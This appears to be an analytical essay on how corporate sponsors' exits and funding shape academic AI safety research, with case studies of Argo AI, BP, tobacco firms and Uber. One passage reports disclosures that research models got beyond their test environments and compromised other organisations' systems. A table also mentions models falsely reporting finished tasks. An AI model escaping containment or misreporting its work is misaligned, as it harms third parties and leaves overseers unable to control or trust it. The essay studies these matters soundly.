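A centre with a legal right to data would keep that right after the company left, but it can't count on keeping anything else the company supplies. A sponsor may leave because it fails, changes its plans or dislikes the findings. It may hire the centre's researchers, or let a grant run out on the agreed date. The cause affects how much warning the researchers get, and whether they could have done anything to keep the sponsor.

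### Argo AI closes

Argo AI told its roughly 2,000 employees on 26 October 2022 that it was closing, 40 months after announcing its five-year centre at Carnegie Mellon. It had been considering a public share offering 18 months earlier, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Ford expected to wait more than five years for a return on fully self-driving cars, so it decided to put its money into driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Volkswagen, the other main backer, also withdrew, Argo found no new investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

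Carnegie Mellon lost its sponsor because the sponsor's backers changed strategy. Nothing suggests that the centre's research influenced the decision.

Wessling (2022) reported in *Argo AI is shutting down* that some of Argo's employees would get job offers from Ford or Volkswagen, and that others would get severance pay with insurance and two bonuses. Those terms would not normally have covered students and university researchers, who were not Argo employees. Deva Ramanan, who led the centre while working for Argo, still had his professorship.

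There seems to be no public account of what happened to the centre's students and unfinished projects. A doctoral student who joined in autumn 2019 would have been starting a fourth year when Argo closed. There also seems to be no public account of how much of the promised $15 million Argo paid. If it paid in equal monthly instalments, it had paid $10 million by the time it closed. The real figure could be higher or lower, since sponsors may pay in advance, start slowly or make a final payment to wind a project down.

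The centre had also promised students access to Argo's vehicles and fleet data, which Spice described as otherwise difficult to obtain. A professor might find another company to pay a student's salary, but nobody else could supply Argo's cars. Researchers could keep using any data Argo had already made public, but their right to keep private data would depend on the contract. At the start, Ramanan had said the researchers wanted to look five to ten years ahead, according to Xconomy's *Carnegie Mellon, Argo AI Form $15M Self-Driving Car Research Center*, but Argo lasted only a little over three years after that.

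### Who loses their post first

An American doctorate in computer science usually takes about five years, but companies often commit money for only three. Stanford's Center for AI Safety and HAI both offer companies three-year terms. Suppose a sponsor commits for three years and a centre admits two doctoral students at the start of each year. The six students need a total of 30 years of support. The sponsor covers three years for each of the first pair, two for each of the second and one for each of the third, for a total of 12 years. Even if the sponsor pays everything it promised, the centre has to find funding for the other 18 years elsewhere.

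The centre could admit all six students in the first year, so that the sponsor covered 18 of the 30 student-years. But it would then have nobody new to work on problems that came up later.

When a sponsor leaves early, the people on the shortest contracts usually lose their jobs first. Another hypothetical centre has a budget of $2 million a year, of which one company pays $1.2 million. When the company leaves, the director decides to protect the students because they can't easily take a half-finished thesis elsewhere.

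| Yearly cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight doctoral students | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Four postdoctoral researchers | $520,000 | $0 |
| Two software engineers | $400,000 | $0 |
| Professors' summer pay | $200,000 | $0 |
| Computing and travel | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $800,000 |

All eight students stay, but the postdocs who helped supervise them and the engineers who maintained their software leave. The professors lose their summer pay but keep their jobs, because the university pays their ordinary salaries. The director can't admit anyone new until some of the eight finish. So the centre might go on publishing for two or three years, and an outsider counting its papers could easily miss the year when new work stopped.

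The order would be different if the remaining $800,000 came from grants for particular projects. A government grant for testing aircraft software can't normally pay a student who works on chatbots, so the director might have to keep a postdoc on the aircraft project and let the student go.

### BP and the Energy Biosciences Institute

In 2007 the oil company BP committed $500 million over ten years to the Energy Biosciences Institute (EBI), which the University of California, Berkeley, ran with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. About $350 million was for open academic research, and the rest was for confidential work by BP staff in the same buildings. The institute mainly studied biofuels, which are fuels made from plants and other organic material. *Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010), a review of ten contracts between energy companies and universities,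 explained that BP had set this subject before the universities applied. It called the agenda relatively narrow, but Berkeley's vice-chancellor for research disagreed.

BP shared control of the institute with the universities. *UC Signs BP Contract, Research Already Underway* (Brenneman, 2007) reports that a nine-member executive committee, with one member from BP, drew up the list of projects. A governance board then accepted or rejected the whole list. Berkeley's winning proposal had given the public institutions three of the board's five seats, but the final contract gave each side four of eight, so BP could block a list it disliked.

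The contract ran until June 2017, but after July 2010 BP could withdraw if it decided the work was no longer technically or commercially viable. The universities could also leave if the institute no longer fitted their principles or if BP changed hands.

The long commitment seems to have changed what people worked on. Chris Somerville, the institute's director, said in a June 2014 talk that the ten-year horizon had been very important in recruiting faculty and had encouraged work on difficult and environmental problems. According to his slides, most of the faculty involved had never worked on biofuels before (Somerville, 2014, *The Energy Biosciences Institute*). This is unusually direct evidence that a sponsor's money drew researchers into a new subject, rather than only going to those already working on it. But Somerville was describing his own institute's success, and he didn't give the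 number of faculty who were new to biofuels.

Six months later BP announced that it was withdrawing $75 million, and the institute began to phase out its research on cellulosic fuels (made from the tough fibre of plants), which had been more than half of its work (Investigate Midwest). IPBiz's *BP pulls plug on funding UC/Berkeley biofuel work* (2015), which reprints a California Magazine report, put the reduction at nearly a third of the 2015 funding and more in the following two years. A third of a $35 million budget is about $12 million, so most of the $75 million must have come out of 2016 and 2017.

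An estimated 150 postdocs, graduate students and support staff would lose their jobs. That was half of the roughly 300 researchers and support staff Somerville counted in June, or about a quarter of the 560 people in Investigate Midwest's broader count. About 15 postdocs at Berkeley would not finish their research. Christopher Rao, who led a project at Illinois, said that just before the decision his group had been planning pilot-scale demonstrations of two technologies, which would have shown BP what it was getting for its money.

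The evidence about BP's motive is fairly good. BP blamed a difficult business environment and "tough strategic choices". Rao blamed the fall in oil and gas prices and BP's weak finances after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for which it faced a fine of up to $13.7 billion. In an internal email, a manager at Shell, a rival with no obvious reason to protect BP's reputation, also blamed BP's finances after the spill (Mehta, 2017, in *Research Collaboration Agreement UC Berkeley*). None of these accounts mentions an unwelcome finding. BP still planned to expand its sugarcane fuel business in Brazil and open its own biosciences centre in San Diego, so it hadn't given up on biofuels altogether.

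A ten-year promise that the sponsor could end after three years was therefore worth less than it looked. It still gave the first doctoral students time to finish, which a three-year grant would not have done.

### The tobacco companies and Gary Huber

A sponsor that leaves because of the findings is more worrying, since it punishes honest work and warns other researchers. The tobacco companies' programme at Harvard Medical School may be an example. In 1972 the companies agreed to pay for five years of research on lung and heart disease under Gary Huber, a lung specialist. The industry's law firm, Shook, Hardy and Bacon, paid for his emphysema project directly, according to PBS Frontline's *Dr. Gary Huber*.

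Accounts differ on who proposed the programme. The historian Robert Proctor reports that it was the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group (TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Institute*). A tobacco executive who visited the laboratory wrote that the researchers had first asked for a smoking machine, and that this request led to the grant.

Much of the documentary record is in *Gary L Huber*, an entry in the campaigning wiki SourceWatch. The entry is openly hostile and accuses Huber of having "sold out" to the industry, but it quotes internal documents at length. In April 1975 an executive at Liggett, one of the companies, wrote that the Harvard project "may wash out, if it can be done gracefully", although the contract bound the companies until late 1977. At least one company was therefore thinking about leaving. But the executive was answering a colleague's questions about costs, and the quoted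 passage gives no sign that Huber's findings were the problem.

The companies then renewed the grant. A draft press release from March 1977 thanked seven tobacco companies and a growers' association for supporting the work for three more years, after about $5 million in the first five. The contract was about to expire, so companies that wanted to distance themselves from the findings could have left then without breaching it.

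Even though the companies renewed the funding, later findings could have driven them away when the extension ended. Showing this would require documents from around 1980 in which the companies gave their reasons. Huber later testified against the industry, after a lawyer suing the companies showed him internal papers that described his project as a public relations ploy. Those papers are evidence of why the companies paid for the research, not of why they stopped.

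The companies may also have wanted to hear bad news early. In 1972 a lawyer at American Brands told the company's chief executive that taking part might be the only way to learn that an ingredient in one of its cigarettes was coming under suspicion. A sponsor with that motive might stay longer if the findings looked bad.

The tobacco industry also did not leave Harvard for good. The university had accepted $2.9 million from the Council for Tobacco Research since 1990, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard got funds from tobacco council*. On this evidence, Harvard is not a proven case of a sponsor leaving because of what researchers found.

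Stronger evidence comes from elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996) reported that Joseph Bumgarner, a former scientist at R.J. Reynolds, had testified that the company's lawyers and executives closed its research on smoking and emphysema in March 1970 because they feared opponents would use the findings in court. The article also reported that the company told him and 25 colleagues to hand their notebooks to the legal department and then fired them. The staff of this company laboratory had none of the protection a university gives, and Bumgarner testified more than 25 years after the events. In the closest university case, drug companies cancelled Roger Winkle's contracts after he found signs that their heart drugs could kill.

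### Uber hires the researchers

A company can also hire away a centre's staff. In February 2015 Uber announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon on mapping, vehicle safety and self-driving technology. It then hired four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center. More than a year later the two sides had not worked together on any project, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016).

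Many of the scientists led projects that other organisations paid for, and the centre lost income when they left. Its projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year from 2011 to 2015. The university projected $14 million for the following year and $17 million for the year after.

In September 2015 Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and doctoral students. The centre's director, Herman Herman, thought Uber had realised the effect of its hiring and wanted to do the right thing. The gift equalled about five months of the centre's lost income, though it paid for different things. Raj Rajkumar, who ran self-driving research elsewhere in the university, pointed out that Uber would benefit from good relations with the place most likely to train its next employees.

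The damage wasn't permanent, and the university soon won four federal research projects worth more than $11 million over three years. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, said he was very happy with how things had ended. The 40 people Uber hired presumably benefited too, since they chose to go. Uber also paid for research at the University of Arizona without hiring the staff, and that work was already under way.

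An AI safety centre may be at greater risk from companies hiring its researchers than from a cancelled grant. Whether or not it has funded the centre, a frontier lab that likes a team's work can offer its members better pay and access to models they could never study from outside. The researchers may do more useful safety work at the company, but they will need its permission to publish, and their students will need new supervisors.

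### Grants that run out

A sponsor's exit is simplest when both sides expect it. Facebook's five-year grant to the Munich AI ethics institute would have ended in 2024 if the company paid on schedule. The institute has survived, and now gets support from companies, research agencies, its university and the Bavarian government. It lists Meta, IBM, Fujitsu, the insurer Munich Re and the German research ministry among its "past and current" supporters (IEAI). The list doesn't separate past supporters from current ones or give amounts, so it's unclear whether Meta still pays, or whether the others have fully replaced its $1.5 million a year.

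Christoph Lütge, the institute's director, had planned for the money to end. He told Times Higher Education that Facebook's grant would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and no new permanent professors. The institute would then be under less pressure to win a second grant, so it would worry less about antagonising Facebook.

His argument is right about the university, which has no permanent salary to cover when a grant ends. It's less convincing for people on temporary contracts, who soon need another job and may want one at a technology company. The institute's projects also tend to be short. In one round it awarded €1.3 million to seven projects over three years (IEAI), and a doctorate often takes longer than that. Each project received about €62,000 a year, which is probably not much more than the cost of one junior researcher.

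The people behind a grant can leave while the company stays, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. University laboratories could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI's own Superalignment team worked on the same problem, but the company dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left.

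Dissolving the team didn't cancel any grant OpenAI had already awarded, because a university's agreement would have been with the company. It isn't clear how much of the $10 million OpenAI paid out, or whether any recipient got a second grant. But the people who understood the projects best, and who might have argued for renewing them, no longer had a team inside the company. A student whose fellowship OpenAI paid in full would still have had to find money for the other four years of a five-year doctorate.

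### How a sponsor gains influence by being able to leave

A director may worry that a critical study will upset a sponsor that has never mentioned leaving. Because the sponsor might leave anyway, the director should count only the risk that the study adds. Suppose the director of the centre in the table guesses that the company has a 10% chance of leaving next year if the study isn't published and a 15% chance if it is. The expected cost of the study is the extra five percentage points multiplied by the company's $1.2 million, or $60,000.

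If *p* is the chance that the sponsor leaves if there is no study, *q* the chance that it leaves if there is one, and *L* what the centre would lose, the study's expected loss is (*q* − *p*) × *L*. The sponsor's influence depends on the difference between *q* and *p*, so a sponsor that is certain to leave has no influence of this kind. More favourable papers from Carnegie Mellon would not have saved Argo. The same reasoning supports Lütge, provided that everyone expects the grant to end. A sponsor that might renew, but has no obligation to, has much more influence than one that has already announced it is leaving.

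*L* can also grow while the sponsor's share of the budget stays the same. A new centre with no students loses little except money if its sponsor leaves. After four years, the same centre may have eight people halfway through their theses and equipment that only the sponsor's engineers can repair, so its director has more to lose.

A fixed term reduces the sponsor's influence until renewal approaches. BP couldn't normally leave the Berkeley institute during its first three years, and Washburn found that most of the other contracts in the review gave universities weaker protection against sudden termination. Washburn still doubted that the academics would feel free to vote to block BP's wishes, because alienating BP could put the institute's long-term support at risk. This is a prediction, and Washburn gives no example of the academics holding back.

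The universities also had a right to leave, but it gave them much less bargaining power because the institute had no other sponsor. Washburn calculated that BP's whole $500 million would come to about 0.26% of its projected profits over ten years, so BP could lose the institute without its shareholders noticing.

According to Drilled, documents that the US Congress obtained from BP include a spreadsheet comparing universities the company funded. BP ranked programmes at Princeton, Harvard and Tufts by how well they fitted priorities such as a "shift to gas", and counted how many graduates it had hired from each. In 2016 BP executives discussed how to reduce the company's payments to Harvard without damaging the relationship. They considered the discussions at Harvard and Tufts "much less relevant to BP" than those at Princeton, partly because Harvard and Tufts directed them.

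BP didn't act on this quickly, and was still paying Harvard $416,000 a year and Tufts $250,000 a year between 2019 and 2021. BP did not extend the Tufts grant when it ended in 2021, though the documents don't establish that low relevance was the reason. Tufts said its researchers had worked without any influence from BP.

For BP to gain influence, the researchers would also have had to know or guess how it judged them. In 2016 two professors who led the Princeton programme gave BP a presentation that included a slide on how it benefited from their work. They may have been trying to keep the money, but researchers routinely explain to funders, including government agencies, why their work is useful. Princeton said that its academics completely controlled the programme. The documents are good evidence that BP thought about leaving, but they do little to show that anyone at the universities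 changed their research because of it.

### Whether an exit frees the centre

A centre that has lost its sponsor can study questions the sponsor would not have paid for, but whether it does depends on who funds it next. After BP's cut, Somerville said the Berkeley institute might have to wait "until oil becomes expensive again", and he named all the big companies in renewable fuels and chemicals as possible replacements (ProMarket). A centre seeking another sponsor in the same industry has little reason to start work that would discourage those companies from funding it.

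Shell replaced BP and signed a five-year, $25 million agreement in March 2017. Its $5 million a year was a seventh of what BP had promised each year for open research. Shell's manager wrote that it was "taking advantage of the huge sunk costs already borne by BP", which had spent more than 60% of its $500 million. The laboratories were already there. A second sponsor can therefore get a say in an institute's work for much less than the first one paid to build it.

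The institute, now called the Energy & Biosciences Institute, has published enough about its topics for a rough comparison. The list of its work with Shell comes from Energy & Biosciences Institute (2024).

| Period | Main sponsor | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2014 | BP, at least $35 million a year promised | Cellulosic fuels (more than half); microbes in oil wells; environmental and economic effects of biofuels |
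| From 2017 | Shell, about $5 million a year | Energy storage; computational materials science and chemistry; dense energy carriers; products from methane; bioenergy; costs and supply chains |
| From 2022 | Shell | The same, with chemical separations, reuse of materials, hydrogen supply chains and nature-based solutions |

After BP left, the agenda became broader but also moved towards what Shell wanted. Shell's manager listed energy storage, computational chemistry and new uses for natural gas among the company's interests, and all three correspond to new topics at the institute. Some projects also became much shorter. Shell paid for six-month pilot projects on turning hydrogen, carbon dioxide and methane into fuels and chemicals (Berkeley Lab), whereas BP had attracted faculty with a ten-year horizon. Pilots may lead to longer grants, but a researcher can't expect to settle a difficult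 environmental question in six months.

Some of BP's original agenda survived after BP left. In *15 Years of IGB*, a University of Illinois article, Sen says all three institutions were still actively pursuing the institute's research questions after its funding ended. By then, the researchers had learned the subject and had crops in the ground. This fits the worked example of industrial selection, in which the shift a sponsor had caused persisted after the sponsor left.

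The comparison is limited because lists of topics don't show how much work each topic got, and energy research changed everywhere between 2007 and 2017. An investigator could do better by following the roughly 120 faculty members in BP's programme from a few years before it began to a few years after the cut. The institute received more than 250 short proposals in its first call and invited about 85 full ones, so the researchers it turned down could serve as a comparison group. BP seems to have left because of oil prices and the spill rather than the findings, which would make it easier to separate the effect of losing money from the effect of having upset the sponsor. The investigator would also need to compare the faculty with biofuel researchers who had other funding, because cheap oil may have made the subject less attractive to everyone.

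Nobody seems to have made a systematic comparison of this kind for an AI safety centre. Carnegie Mellon would be a good place to start, since Argo's closure gives a clear date and the centre's earlier papers are public. If its professors moved from perception to safety assurance after October 2022, Argo's funding had probably kept them working on perception. If they kept publishing on perception with other funding, their own interests and skills would be the better explanation.

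## The arguments for and against taking the money

No one has yet measured how AI companies' money affects AI safety research, so universities deciding whether to accept it can reason only from other industries and from the companies' incentives. People who reason this way reach opposite conclusions.

### The argument against

The case for refusing the money runs as follows:

1. AI companies stand to lose from some findings about safety.
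2. A sponsor affects which findings researchers look for and publish.
3. Readers can't correct for this influence.
4. So universities should refuse the companies' money or tightly limit it.

Some research findings could cost AI companies money. Strauss and colleagues note that Character.AI, a chatbot company, faced lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. By 2025 AI developers also faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits. A sound study showing that a design feature makes teenagers dependent would help the people suing. But the fact that some findings are costly doesn't show that universities should refuse all company money. Critics need a further reason to turn down a grant for work that the company sincerely wants to succeed.

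The evidence that sponsors influence findings comes mostly from tobacco, medicine and energy. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies are trying to influence academics, because no lawsuit had uncovered the necessary documents. They argue that the money can sway professors even if the companies don't intend it to. Their evidence includes leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. They speculate that companies may put grants to professors through similar public relations checks.

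Researchers who take company money often defend it by saying that the company never dictated their results. Callender, in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, finds this defence too individualistic and likens it to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. An honest scientist can still be useful to a company that funds them because their topic is convenient. Callender's argument holds for a field as a whole, but it gives no reason to think that any particular scientist's results are wrong.

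Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, doubts that company funding has much influence, at least in philosophy. Kumar is enthusiastic about AI but has taken no money from the industry. He argues that most work on AI ethics is already critical, that journals reward criticism, and that academics have their own reasons to resent a technology that makes their jobs harder, so a few company-funded enthusiasts would make the field more balanced. Callender replied that public and non-profit money also paid for most of the research linking smoking to cancer, yet a minority of industry-funded work had an outsized effect on legislators and the media. Kumar's argument also applies poorly to technical safety research, where companies produced about a third of the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted.

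Readers could correct for a bias if they knew its size. Suppose independent testers call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 30% of the time, while sponsored testers do so 95% and 60% of the time. A reader who starts out undecided should be 75% confident that a model is safe after a favourable independent report, but only 61% confident after a favourable sponsored one. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI, so a reader who learns that a company paid for a study has reason to be more doubtful but can't tell by how much. Even a reader who knew the percentages couldn't use them to correct for studies that were never carried out.

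#### Disclosure or separation

For this reason Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only shows that a problem exists. They prefer "sequestration", which means ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and researchers. They would require anyone who claims to study how the companies' technology affects society to be financially independent of them, though they find company money more acceptable for research on technical problems. Full separation would be hard even for Abdalla and Abdalla. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed a past internship at Google and funding from the Vector Institute, which industry partly supports.

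Other critics ask only for disclosure. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) called on philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. Callender said they wanted transparency, "not disassociation", though he thought refusing money was right in special cases such as tobacco and public health. Kumar thinks their comparison with tobacco commits them to more, because people who believe that AI companies resemble Philip Morris would want the funded research to stop, not just carry a disclosure note.

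Callender's paper on funding bans suggests a way to identify the special cases. It adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a monarch hires counsellors to investigate questions and report what they find. It would be irrational for the monarch to pressure them into reporting anything else. Callender adds an outsider who offers to pay some of the counsellors. The monarch can refuse the money if he has good evidence that the outsider is trying to deceive the court. A university can likewise refuse a funder that suppresses unfavourable results, ghostwrites papers, hides its funding or attacks its critics.

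This test depends on how a funder behaves, not what it sells, so a solar power company could fail it and the maker of a dangerous product could pass. A university would need evidence about each AI company's own behaviour and couldn't rely on the tobacco industry's record.

Many academics oppose even a ban on tobacco money. In 2007 a University of California faculty council voted 43 to 4 against such a ban, on grounds of academic freedom. Under a ban, professors can still study the same topic with other funding, but that is little help if nobody else will fund the work.

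### The argument for

The case for accepting the money starts from this shortage of other funders:

1. Some safety research needs models, skills and sums of money that public funders do not supply.
2. Companies know where their systems fail.
3. Without the companies' support, the work would not be done.
4. So a university that refuses the support makes the public less safe.

OpenAI made part of this case when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argued that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do research that depends on their models and a lot of computing power. But it said labs have no comparative advantage in many other useful kinds of research, and that outsiders should pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. A mathematician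 working on such an idea mainly needs a salary, which any funder could pay.

Funding for alignment research is short. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund totalled £27 million, so the 60 projects received at most £450,000 each on average. At that rate, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million. Britain has promised more than five times that amount in public money to its AI biosecurity laboratory, so a government could close this gap. Until one does, universities can't use that money to pay people.

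The gap is much wider in research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for studying misinformation and disinformation totalled $267 million over four years. Most of Meta's spending has nothing to do with harm, but 1% of it would exceed all four years of federal grants.

Academics also have limited access to the most advanced models, though researchers may overestimate how much more a company job would give them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researcher David Krueger says many people feel they must work in industry to study these models. Some company employees, however, report having little more access than academics.

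Recent incidents support the claim that companies know where their systems fail. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. A university that wants to study such failures needs the companies' knowledge, but a grant doesn't guarantee that a company will share it.

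Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but the study also stressed the value of companies' data and skilled staff. One participant thought companies doing risky research should be "more academic", which is a reason for universities to work with them.

#### Whether the work would happen anyway

The argument for taking the money depends mostly on the premise that the work would otherwise not be done, which is also the hardest premise to check. Academics with company ties don't always rely on it. Daniel Greco and Patrick Lin, for example, did not claim that their research would be impossible without a company. Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, replied to O'Connor and Callender that he didn't object to disclosure but worried about what might follow, such as journals refusing to review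 work connected with industry. Lin, who also counted himself among the people the letter was about, signed it but warned against burdensome reporting rules.

Another common defence is that if one university turns the money down, another will take it. *The ethics of collaborations between academia and commercial parties* (Herzog, 2025) treats this as a coordination problem. Each university may prefer that nobody take the money, but none wants to be the only one to lose it. Herzog hopes universities will agree on a common response, though she calls that "a tall order" as long as universities judge researchers by the money they bring in.

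A defender can't argue both that refusing a grant would make the public less safe and that another university would accept it anyway. Refusal stops the work only if nobody else would take the money. Critics have a similar difficulty, because a refusal that only moves the grant elsewhere leaves the company's influence on the field much as it was. The refusal still keeps one more university independent, which matters if, as Chesterman and Loy argue, universities should act as counterweights to private interests and not try to compete with company laboratories.

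Company money can also draw people away from other work. A centre might have five researchers studying whether chatbots make teenagers dependent. If a company paid for five more people to study how to make models follow instructions, and two of the original five joined them, the centre would have seven people on instructions and three on dependence. Counting only the five new posts would miss that loss. The grant is worth taking if seven researchers on instructions will do more good than two on dependence, and if the company's influence doesn't spoil their work. More research doesn't make the public safer if it gives people false confidence in a dangerous product.

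### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the two industries on four aims: improving their public image, influencing universities' decisions, influencing what scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics. They find similarities on all four, but some are much stronger than others.

From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics and fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. These ties gave technology companies many chances to shape the discussion, but many machine learning experts work for those companies, so organisers without ties may have been hard to find.

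Imperial Tobacco openly retaliated against the University of Toronto by withholding its usual funding from a law conference there after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla give no equally direct example of a technology company punishing a university. The New Statesman has reported something milder, that academics sometimes tell journalists they won't comment on an issue because it concerns a company that funds them.

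Abdalla and Abdalla also chose tobacco partly for its emotional force. Academics who read early drafts insisted that peer review was enough protection, and engaged more critically once the comparison had provoked a "negative gut reaction". Medical journals had peer review too, and it didn't stop the tobacco companies, so the comparison is a fair reply. But a comparison chosen to provoke disgust can lead readers to assume that technology companies are guilty. Abdalla and Abdalla call it "polarizing and imperfect", and accept that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm.

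A cigarette maker could not remove the harm and still sell cigarettes, but an AI company can often fix a fault and sell a better product. AI companies are more like drug makers in this respect. Callender uses drug makers as an example of an industry whose interests can match the public's, because drugs that work are profitable.

Frontier labs also warn the public about their technology, whereas tobacco companies denied the danger of their products for decades. OpenAI called AI alignment and safety a problem of "unprecedented importance" when it announced its grant. Kumar's less flattering explanation is that research on whether AI threatens human survival may help companies by making the technology look historically powerful. Sincere concern and self-promotion would both lead a company to fund such research, so the funding doesn't reveal the motive. A company's willingness to fund research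 that might support delaying its own next model would be better evidence.

If a company's new model would bring in $300 million a month, a study that persuaded a regulator to require four more months of testing would postpone $1.2 billion in revenue. The company might sincerely want a safe model and still hope that the study would find the extra testing unnecessary. Findings that support lawsuits or tighter regulation also cost it money, and in this respect the comparison with tobacco holds reasonably well.

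Another difference is that scientists still disagree in good faith about many of AI's effects. By the middle of the twentieth century they had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, so outsiders could eventually recognise the industry's doubts as manufactured. The uncertainty about AI makes it unfair to treat every reassuring study as propaganda, but it also gives a sponsor more room to influence what people believe.

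### Whose interests a question serves

Whether a company's money is dangerous depends on the research question. A useful test is whether the company would be glad for everyone to know the true answer, whatever it is.

| Question | Interests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Why does a coding assistant sometimes delete files that its user wanted to keep? | Same | Customers will leave if it goes on happening |
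| Does a new training method stop a model from falsely reporting that it has finished a task? | Same | The company can sell a more reliable model, and won't want to waste money on a method that fails |
| Would a less engaging chatbot make fewer teenagers dependent? | Different | A yes could reduce use of the product and help people suing the company |
| Should the next model wait until outsiders have tested it? | Different | A yes would delay revenue and might help a competitor |

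This division differs from the one Abdalla and Abdalla draw between technical problems and ethics. Measuring how often a chatbot's safeguards fail and fixing those safeguards are both technical problems, but a high failure rate would embarrass the company, while a fix would probably be welcome. A centre could spend years on fixes without publishing the failure rate.

A company and other people may both want to know whether a fix works but disagree about using it. Suppose a fault costs the company $10 million and other people $90 million, and a fix costs $30 million. The fix would save $70 million overall but leave the company $20 million worse off, unless the law made it pay for the harm to others. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, published by a charitable fund, makes a related argument that labs have an incentive to prefer solutions that improve their finances. The fund also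 had an interest, since it was arguing for its own role.

The division creates a problem for defenders of company money. A company has the most reason to pay its own staff to study questions on which its interests match the public's, so that work is more likely to happen without a university. The public most needs universities to study the questions the company would rather avoid, and company money does the most damage to research on those questions. Defenders can reply that companies underinvest even in research they want, because competitors can copy a published method without sharing the cost. University research can help all the companies, and one that pays for it may be doing the public a service.

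### One centre and four possible payers

A thought experiment can separate objections to companies from objections to funders in general. Suppose the hypothetical centre with ten researchers gets 90% of its budget from one funder. It studies whether one company's chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it and how often the chatbot's safeguards fail. The staff and budget then stay the same, and only the funder changes.

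| Payer | Finding it would least like | What it could supply besides money |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's maker | This chatbot harms teenagers | The model, its engineers and its user records |
| A rival AI company | All such chatbots harm teenagers | Its own models and its knowledge of similar faults |
| A charity | The danger it cares about is minor | Usually little |
| A state | A system it uses or promotes is dangerous | Public computers, and perhaps a legal power to obtain records |

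If the rival pays for the research, the incentive partly reverses. The rival would gain from bad news about the other company's chatbot, so it has no reason to hide the harm and some reason to exaggerate it. Google has objected to this kind of funding. When the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, criticised Google's payments to academics, Google questioned the work because its competitor Oracle funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google was accepting their argument that a funder's commercial interests can distort research.

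A charity's priorities can shape research too. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a philosophy group that will concentrate on the largest-scale challenges of transformative AI. The gift may fund excellent work, but it also influences which problems philosophers study. Kumar criticises the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities, more strongly, and cites reports that academics have twisted their research to fit its commitment to social justice. The John Templeton Foundation, a charity that also has its own interests, supported Kumar's essay.

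States can also avoid funding research on awkward questions. Callender recalls that the US Congress restricted federal funding for research on gun violence for more than two decades, and that private funders sustained the field. A ban on their money would have badly damaged it. Universities may also fear offending a foreign state they depend on for income. Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate influence as the modern thought police of AI research* cites a report that British universities' reliance on tuition fees from Chinese students encourages academics to censor themselves.

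Sponsors affect research whether or not they are companies, though the direction of the influence varies. A critic who objects to funding from the chatbot's maker would therefore have to base the objection on the maker's financial stake in the results. The critic would also have to accept that the centre could lose the user records if a charity replaced the maker, and that its study of teenagers might be much weaker without them.

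A defender of the funding would have to concede that the same ten people could do most of the same work with money from a charity or a state. They therefore need the chatbot maker's money only if nobody else is willing to pay. They also need the maker's records, but the maker could supply those without paying anyone's salary. A defender who would distrust a rival-funded report on the chatbot has to accept that readers may distrust one funded by its maker.

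In reality, the staff would change with the funder. Each funder would probably have chosen a different director, who would have hired different people and might never have proposed the study of teenagers.

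## Arrangements meant to keep a sponsored centre independent

Every funder has some stake in what a centre finds, so universities and funders have tried many ways of limiting a funder's influence over the findings. They describe most of these arrangements as independent. The word may mean that researchers can publish freely, that the budget comes from several sources, or only that no company is paying.

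Under a stricter definition, a centre is independent of a payer if the payer can't determine its questions, staff, data and models, or publications, and if the centre could continue without the payer's money. Independence in this sense is a matter of degree and is relative to a particular payer, so a centre can be independent of every AI company and still depend heavily on a state governor.

### What each arrangement protects

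| Arrangement | Decisions it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding | None, though readers can allow for the funding | Patchy in technology research |
| Publication guarantee | Publication | Philip Morris accepted one at the University of Virginia |
| Scientific board without company seats | Choice among proposals | Scientists ranked the tobacco council's ordinary grants, but most of its money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health |
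| Several sponsors | Renewal, if their interests and finances differ | Tobacco companies paid jointly and shared the same worries |
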